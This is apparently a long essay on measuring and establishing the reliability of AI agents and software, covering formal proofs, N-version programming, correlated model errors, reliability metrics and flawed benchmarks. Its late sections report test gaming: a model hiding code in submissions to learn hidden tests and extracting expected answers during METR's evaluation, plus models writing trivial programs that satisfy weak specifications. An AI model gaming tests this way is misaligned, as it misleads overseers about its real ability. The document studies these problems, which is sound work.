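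Both curves also assume that tasks get steadily easier for the agent as they get shorter for people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The 99% horizon in the table falls in about this range, so giving the agent a 5-minute task instead of a 20-minute one may improve its chances much less than the curves suggest. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would move an agent's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would have much less effect on the rate at which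 horizons double.

METR revised its measurements on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. It says METR found that models were still improving exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker at work requiring judgement. Longer tasks help to measure a strong agent's 50% horizon but do little for its 99% horizon, which METR says would take many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure. Faulty tasks would also matter more at 99%, because if a design mistake makes one task in 100 impossible, even a perfect agent cannot score above 99%.

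An agent's reliability can also change with the setting. METR's older tasks were self-contained, with success criteria that a computer could check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data on its own research work, that the 80% horizon on that work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. A company that wants to know whether an agent is 99.9% reliable at a particular job therefore has to test it on that job. By the rule of three, this takes about 3,000 representative attempts without a failure. That is feasible for sorting invoices, where a company may have thousands of examples and can check each answer, but much less so for a task that takes a person two days.

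## How software that was proved correct has performed

A proof can give people more confidence in a program than testing alone, but no more than they have in the proof and its assumptions. Computer scientists have disagreed since the 1970s about how much confidence that is. Several substantial programs now have machine-checked proofs, so the arguments can be compared with how those programs have performed.

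### The dispute over what a proof establishes

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (1979) began the dispute with *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because of their colleagues' scrutiny, and rarely because somebody has written out every step. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, where a mistake would probably come to light. Many theorems fail this examination. Abrams and Zelkowitz (1995), in *Striving for correctness*, quote an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, some of which others later contradict.

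De Millo and his colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They saw little reason to believe such proofs, because nobody would ever read them. They also pointed out that real programs keep changing and that their specifications can be as long and untidy as the programs.

Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proof, dismissed an early version of the paper as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected in 1979 that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, and that a vote cannot settle the question. Lamport was right, but De Millo and his colleagues were asking what justifies people in believing that a theorem follows from its axioms.

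Proof assistants, which are programs in which people write proofs for a computer to check, provide a better answer. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) explains that each one has a small logical kernel that mechanically checks every step. Many people can read the kernel, and every proof checked with it also tests it. The kernel therefore gets the scrutiny that De Millo and his colleagues wanted, and the individual proofs no longer need it, although people still need to read the specification.

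James Fetzer, a philosopher, thought De Millo and his colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he argued that logic can prove things about a program as a piece of mathematics, but that claims about how a program makes a physical machine behave concern causes and effects, and only observation can support them. Abrams and Zelkowitz give the example that i + 1 is greater than i for every integer i, but on a real computer, adding 1 to a large enough i may overflow and give a negative number. A proof could account for overflow by using a better model of the computer, but it would still assume that the chip adds in the way its manual describes.

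Ten computer scientists, including Peter Neumann of the RISKS digest, attacked Fetzer's article in a letter to the journal in 1989. They protested that they had never claimed, as he said they did, that a proof about a program guarantees how hardware will behave. Load calculations for a bridge also rely on assumptions about steel, and they are still worth doing. But Abrams and Zelkowitz point out that programs are not continuous in the way bridges are, so a small omission from a model of a computer can make the answer completely wrong.

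Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, had described a further gap in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack after its radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon. A proof of the software would not have prevented this, because the program and its specification both depend on somebody's model of the world. If the model leaves out the moon, a program that meets its specification can still raise a false alarm. Advocates of proof could accept this, because checking the model is part of validation, which is separate from proof. They needed to show that proof removes enough errors to justify its cost.

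### An operating-system kernel

The kernel of an operating system controls memory and the processor for every other program, so a bug in it can undermine all of them. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein, Kevin Elphinstone and colleagues reported what they believed was the first proof of correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code and 600 of assembly. The proof was about 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle, or 23 lines for every line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

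The specification describes what each kernel operation does, but not how. The proof shows that the C code can behave only in ways the specification allows. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) notes that the code therefore cannot crash or run into behaviour that the C language leaves undefined. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops programs from changing or reading data they have no right to, apart from what they can infer from timing.

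Proving the kernel correct also improved its code. People using the kernel had found 16 defects before the proof work began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. The kernel was later tried in a helicopter that Boeing had adapted to fly without a pilot. Professional hackers started with control of one part of the helicopter's computer and failed to break into the rest in a few weeks of attacks. That result is encouraging, but it cannot rule out a rare flaw.

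In 2009 the seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the handling of the processor's caches and the hardware were all correct. The team later removed the compiler from this list for one type of processor by checking that the compiled program matched the C code. They could not do the same for the hardware. In January 2018, researchers disclosed a hardware failure of the kind Fetzer had in mind. Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors, let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. It did not contradict any theorem about seL4, but the developers had to add a defence to the Intel version.

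### A compiler under random testing

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. If it makes a mistake, a correct program can give wrong results. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the main stages of translation preserve a program's meaning.

For the 2011 paper *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs whose meaning the language fully defines. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

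The researchers also found a few bugs in CompCert. Some were in the early stages that read and interpret the C code, which the proof did not then cover. Others arose because the model of the target processor left out a sixteen-bit limit on numbers in certain instructions, so the compiler produced instructions with numbers too large to fit. The researchers found no wrong translations in the proved stages, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding stages. By early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time looking for wrong translations in CompCert, and the version then in development produced none.

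This is probably the best evidence that proof works, because the same test found many errors in ordinary compilers. It doesn't rule out errors, however. By the rule of three, after six years of processor time without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one failure every two years of the same testing. The proof justifies more confidence than the testing alone, if its assumptions hold.

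### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers work together to provide one service and must keep their data consistent even when some of them crash or messages are lost. Such systems are hard to get right, which makes them good candidates for proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems that had been proved correct, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

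- Eleven came from wrong assumptions about the unproved code that connects each system to its operating system, disk and network. For example, Verdi could lose data if a computer crashed while it was updating a saved snapshot.
- Three were in specifications. IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out each client request exactly once, so a version that repeated requests could also have passed.
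- Two were in the verification tools. One tool could report that a faulty program had passed when the prover had in fact crashed.

None of the 16 errors was in the protocols, the rules the computers use to reach agreement. Protocol errors are common in distributed systems that haven't been proved correct, and the proofs were meant mainly to prevent them.

seL4, CompCert and these three systems follow the same pattern. The proofs removed almost all errors of the kind they covered, and the known failures came from the specification, the tools, the hardware or the unproved code next to the proved part. Abrams and Zelkowitz had seen this in 1995 in secure operating systems, where developers followed a formal security model but also added privileged programs that the model did not include, and defended them with informal arguments. The sample is small, and the distributed systems were research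 prototypes. A proof also tells reviewers where to look, so they may have searched its edges more thoroughly than its centre.

The pattern makes testing more efficient. Fonseca and his colleagues built tests aimed at the boundary between proved and unproved code, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs. But the pattern only partly supports premise 2 of the argument for supervision. Proof can show that an important component meets its specification, though it hasn't shown this for a whole system, including the hardware and everything connected to it.

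### Proofs written by AI

Most software projects could not afford a proof like seL4's. If AI could write proofs cheaply, developers could prove much more of a system correct and redo the proofs whenever the program changed. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models formal specifications and asked them to write both a program and a proof that it met the specification. They coined "vericoding" to contrast with "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an informal description and no one proves the code correct.

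Nine models attempted tasks in three languages. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, whereas in Lean the model has to supply more of it. In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and the models had only five attempts at each, or ten on the hardest set.

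By May 2026 these Lean results were badly out of date. Yao, a student at MIT, reran 423 of the tasks under conditions close to the original, and a newer model, GPT-5.4, solved 25%. He then let the model reason before answering, gave it a record of its earlier attempts and let it search a library of existing theorems. With these changes it solved 60% of the tasks with up to ten calls to the model per task, and 95% with up to fifty. The ten-call run cost about 15 cents a task, assuming favourable discounts from the provider. Much of the improvement came from how Yao ran the model, so a score from a short run can greatly understate what a model can do.

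Large programs are harder to prove correct because their parts depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing and proving 43 collections of related program files, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 collections within the 90-minute time limit. Most of the unfinished collections required the agent to discover general facts about the whole program before it could prove anything else.

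Newer models have done better when they only have to write proofs about an existing program. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested several for the company that built the framework named in the title, using 100 such tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 without the framework. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 without it and 100 with it, at a total cost of $62. Only 88 of those 100 passed a stricter check of their assumptions, because some relied on results in the existing code that nobody had fully proved. Lwin did not run the other 400 tasks in the benchmark.

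The same framework has produced much longer proofs. With GPT-6 Astra and some strategic guidance from a human operator, it completed about 28,600 lines of Lean on the logical theory behind some proof assistants. That is roughly a seventh the length of the seL4 proof, though the subject is pure logic, with exact definitions. AI work on seL4 itself looked less advanced in March 2026. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* uses a seL4 theorem that human experts proved in three steps to illustrate why existing language models struggled with such proofs.

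AI has made small proofs very easy to produce and fairly long ones possible. None of these studies used AI to prove a whole operating-system kernel correct, so they do not show how much AI would reduce the 20 person-years that seL4 took.

### Who checks the specifications

A proof is of little use if the specification is wrong, and AI can now produce such proofs in large numbers. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each combination of language and task source, a little over a hundred in all. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of these solutions, the model had solved a different problem from the one intended. When a specification was weak enough to allow a trivial program, models sometimes wrote one, similar to the sorting routine that always returns an empty list.

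Yao left out several groups of tasks because AI had written their specifications from informal descriptions or Python code, or because some came from code collected online. Even so, 234 of the 423 tasks he kept had been translated into Lean by a language model. His 95% measures how often the specifications were met, whether or not those specifications are right.

Ye and colleagues checked their specifications more carefully. Human curators reviewed every one, and agents could submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that several contradicted each other. These proofs exposed errors the curators had missed. The team acknowledges that such proofs cannot reveal a specification that is consistent but requires the wrong behavior. In five cases, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove. The new programs still met every specification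 because none covered speed.

Lwin's framework guards against a different problem, in which an agent quietly changes the meaning of the theorem it is supposed to prove. Suppose a program must return the greatest number in a set. If the agent redefines "greatest" to mean only "a member of the set", the theorem's wording stays the same, but a program that returns any member will satisfy it. The framework rejects such redefinitions, and a second AI session reviews each proof without seeing how the first one arrived at it. These checks ensure that the agent proved the theorem it received, but someone still has to decide whether it was the right theorem to prove.

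Tests can help show whether a specification matches what its writers intended. *AxDafny* (2026) translated proved solutions to contest problems into Python and ran them on the original tests. If a proved program fails a valid test, either the specification does not match that intent or the translation is wrong. But tests reveal only the mistakes that their writers thought to look for. People therefore check specifications by reading them as well as by testing the programs, but no machine can determine what they intended. As proofs take less effort, this checking will make up a larger share of the effort that remains.

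### Proving that an AI system is safe

All these projects use AI to write ordinary programs, which people can then examine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed applying similar methods to AI systems themselves. The proposal has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may be probabilistic, such as one that establishes an upper limit on the chance of harm.

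Some AI researchers use a looser definition of verification than this. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) also counts "qualitative or quantitative justifications" that a system meets its specification, even if they include no proof.

For a driverless car, the world model would describe how vehicles and pedestrians move, and the specification might limit the chance of a collision to one in a billion per hour. The verifier would have to prove that the car's planned manoeuvres stay within that limit. The proposal partly answers Smith's objection, because it states the world model explicitly, so people can criticise it. But it doesn't ensure that the model is accurate. If the model assumes that nobody on a pavement moves faster than a runner, a child on an electric scooter could enter the road faster than the model allows, and the proof would still be valid.

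Andrew Dickson made this point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong. He argued that proofs apply to symbols, so they can only guarantee things about a rough approximation of the physical world, usually over a short period. The dangers that most concern supporters of the proposal, such as engineered diseases, involve living things and human societies, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a good model, somebody would have to measure the starting conditions accurately and keep inspecting the equipment to confirm it still matched the model. He also doubted that AI would improve soon enough to remove these obstacles.

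The results since then show that AI can take over much of the work of writing proofs. They do little to answer Parnas's main objection, because each proof concerned a program or mathematical object that was already completely defined. Nobody has an equally complete definition of a city street, just as nobody had one of the missile attack that worried him. His objection is weaker where engineers can keep the model simple and leave a wide margin for error. For example, engineers modelling how quickly a train brakes can assume the worst conditions the train will ever meet.

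Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, claims that the behavioural properties of AI systems can be refuted but never proved. Engineers can verify a traditional system by modelling it as a set of states and the steps between them. Sifakis argues that neural networks are too opaque for this, so engineers have to rely on testing.

Sifakis adds that testing is also less informative for AI than for ordinary software. Testers of ordinary software can check that they have run every line of code, but no comparable measure of coverage exists for a neural network. Testers also often concentrate on the hardest situations, assuming that a system that copes with those will cope with easier ones. Sifakis reports that this assumption fails for AI drivers in simulation, because one that gets through a complex junction may fail at the same junction with less traffic. Language models are harder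 still to test because people often have to interpret an answer before they can say whether it is correct.

Engineers can sometimes prove such properties, so the claim that they can only refute them is too strong. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved properties of neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, for every input in a stated range. One property required a network to give no turning advice when the other aircraft was far enough away. But each network had only 300 artificial neurons and took five numbers as input, so its designers could state precisely what they wanted. Sifakis's argument is stronger for large models that work from images or language, because nobody can write such a statement for them. Engineers can still test these models and use the rule of three to establish an upper limit on the failure rate.

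Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by proving that the software around an AI model is correct, instead of proving the model correct. If seL4 confines an AI agent to one part of a computer, the agent cannot alter files elsewhere, however its model behaves, as long as the hardware works as assumed and the kernel's permissions are set correctly. To confine the agent, the engineers only have to specify what it may access. The proof does not protect against a bad decision about something the agent has permission to change.

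## Experiments on programmers and AI agents

Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish that separately written versions of a program fail independently enough for use in an airliner. Experiments can still show whether their failures are even roughly independent, and researchers have now run such experiments on both human programmers and AI models.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

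In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program from one specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a group of echoes would fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the answers. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out a mistake that several students had made.

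Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs.

Let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. If the programs fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

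Suppose the programs fail independently, program i fails on a given input with probability pᵢ, and P₀ is the chance that none fails. The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is then the sum of P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over all the programs, and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of inputs, out of a million, on which two or more programs fail. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

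About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program had to use. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these mistakes, because an earlier project had already used it and exposed its ambiguities. All the common faults in their preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so the mistakes did not come from one university's teaching.

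Programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs by different authors then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and a program fails on one tenth of those and never on the rest. Its failure rate is one in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two such programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but they actually do so once in 10,000.

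Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The experiment covered one application, the programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer among them shared several faults with others. The original paper cautiously concluded that engineers who assume that versions fail independently will overestimate the combined system's reliability. It did not conclude that multiple versions are useless.

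Multiple versions are also useful when the system has a safe state. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway installation that runs two separately written programs and turns the signals red if they disagree. Such a system doesn't have to determine which program is right, but it can't catch mistakes that both programs make in the same way.

### The same experiment with AI agents

AI agents have made it cheap to write extra versions of a program, so *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of the students who wrote the original 27 versions. It kept the specification, the 200-test entrance requirement and the million random inputs. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 combinations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entrance tests.

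Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed on the million inputs, and the worst failed on 10,469. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail on 115 inputs, but Ron and colleagues counted 429. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program must find the smallest circle that contains them. These programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several competing agent systems.

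Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and counted how often at least two of the three failed together. Single programs averaged 387 failures, while groups averaged 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The researchers consider this strong evidence that the method is worth using.

If the programs had failed independently, their failure rates imply that the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs per million, some 400 times fewer than it did. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, and the researchers found exactly 419 joint failures within each programming language. This suggests that voting removed nearly all the mistakes found in only one program but had almost no effect on the one that programs shared.

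One specification cannot show how general this is. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. They measured what share of the possible benefit a vote delivers:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability) / (reliability if independent − average reliability).

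With five programs in each vote, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91. The effectiveness was 0.44, but only 0.24 when all five programs came from the same model. Asking a model to reason step by step or to try something unconventional made little difference. The failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a spare version would be most useful.

The contest problems had exact specifications, and Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that almost all or almost none of the programs solved. Most of their models were small or fairly old by mid-2026. The overlap may therefore differ for the strongest models on ordinary work.

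### Using one AI model to check another

A company may prefer to have one model do the work and a second one check it. Suppose the first model makes a mistake in 2% of jobs, and the checker catches 95% of the mistakes that engineers plant to test it. If it did as well on real mistakes, 0.1% of jobs would be delivered with a mistake. But suppose the checker shares the misconceptions behind 40% of the first model's mistakes and misses all of those. It then catches 57% of real mistakes, and 0.86% of jobs are delivered with a mistake, nearly nine times as many. Testing with planted mistakes would not reveal this unless the engineers planted some that reflect the shared misconceptions.

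Several recent studies have found that models share many of their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% that the best single model scored. Part of that shortfall is expected, because a vote gives the weaker models the same weight as the best one.

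Forecasts show a similar overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n forecasters have errors of equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, the error of their average forecast has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

For three independent forecasters, averaging removes two thirds of the variance. With a correlation of 0.77, it removes only 15%.

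Using models from different companies does not guarantee much independence between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong. In code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Multiple-choice questions may explain some of the difference. When only one wrong option is tempting, good models that fail will probably choose it for the same reason people do. To account for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often other models choose the same wrong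 answer to the same question.

These studies measured whether models make the same mistakes when they answer questions, not whether one model notices another's mistakes. A model may spot an error in another's work that it would have made itself. But a checker that runs the code or requires a proof uses evidence independent of the models' shared assumptions, so it should catch more of the mistakes they share than a second model's review would.

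### Twelve measures of reliability

Most benchmarks give each agent one attempt at each task and report the share it completes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton argue that this leaves out much of what an employer needs to know. They borrow four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and divide them into twelve metrics.

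| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; time and money used |
| Robustness | Whether it still succeeds when conditions change slightly | Tool failures; altered data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its results | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
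| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how serious the results are | Compliance; severity of harm |

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to the everyday meaning of "reliable". The researchers run each of T tasks several times and find the share of successful runs, p̂ₜ, for each task. The score is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, because the squared term is 1 whether p̂ₜ is 1 or 0. Both agents are 80% accurate. If they attempt each task five times, the consistent agent succeeds every time on 80% of the tasks, while the erratic one can expect to do so on only 0.8⁵, or 33%.

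An employer can find out which tasks the consistent agent fails and give them to somebody else. The erratic agent's advantage is that, given five attempts at a task, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once. But that helps only if something can tell a successful attempt from a failed one, and an agent working alone often has no way to check.

An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If an improved version succeeds on three attempts in five, the score falls to 0.04, although the agent has become more useful. The expected score also depends on the number of runs, K. For a true success rate p, it is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. With the five runs the Princeton team used, the 80% agent would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, so the measurements somewhat overstate the consistency of erratic agents.

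Measuring predictability also requires more than one metric. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

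Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

- OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 at two settings, and GPT-5.5
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant work such as browsing the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with an airline's customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways and, in separate runs, made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also changed the format of the data and asked each agent to rate its confidence at the end.

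Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, including the newest, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents generally handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse than older ones. The newest models also broke fewer rules, and charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation.

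The finding that reliability has hardly improved depends partly on how the team built the overall score. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and only a third of the consistency part concerns outcomes, meaning whether the agent succeeds. The rest concerns whether it takes the same steps and uses the same resources, which may matter to an auditor but probably not to a customer waiting for a refund. Most models already scored near the maximum for handling tool failures and data formats, so those metrics had little room to rise. The team left safety out of the overall score so that averaging would not hide rare but serious violations. Outcome consistency is less open to these objections, and it was also low.

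The team tested one agent design on each benchmark and used a language model to judge safety, and they warn that other designs might behave quite differently. They also did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Their recommendation that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy does not depend on the exact scores. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a good assistant when a person approves each output, but when it works alone, all of those failures reach the customer.

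### Tests that are themselves wrong

The Princeton team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. With those tasks removed, agents looked more accurate and better calibrated, since an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

A test is a small specification, so it can have gaps like any other. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming agents, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent sees a description of the problem and the project's code, but not the tests. Its change must pass tests that failed before the fix, without breaking tests that already passed. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

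In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of the solution that the description did not mention. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail.
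- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem came from a change that had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description mentioned only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But some models could solve such problems because their training data included the answers. The original fixes were public, and each of the three models that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, which it had apparently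 learned from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing that benchmark too. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249 in a separate review, so the company estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading.

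By then the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least a tenth of all the tasks must be broken ones that the best model passed. Some of its successes may therefore not be real, and some of its failures may not be its fault, so nobody can work out its true success rate from the total.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects whether they would accept 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human changes. To allow for this noise, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers approved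 34% of the time would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR points out that the agents had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise after comments, so better instructions or a round of feedback might remove many of the objections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

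Human approval also seems to be an imperfect standard, since maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. They were reviewing old problems without their usual automatic checks, which may explain some of the rejections, but they may also disagree about what a good change is. If so, no test could match all of their judgements, and an agent's measured reliability would depend on whose judgement the test reflects.

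An agent can also exploit the gaps in a test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent design. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

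| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest informative tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. In many of these attempts the model passed the tests without doing what their designers wanted, just as the sorting routine that returns an empty list satisfies its specification. It makes sense for a company that plans to leave an agent unsupervised to count such attempts as failures, because an agent that looks up the answers instead of doing the work may also cheat on the company's own checks.

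### From test results to real work

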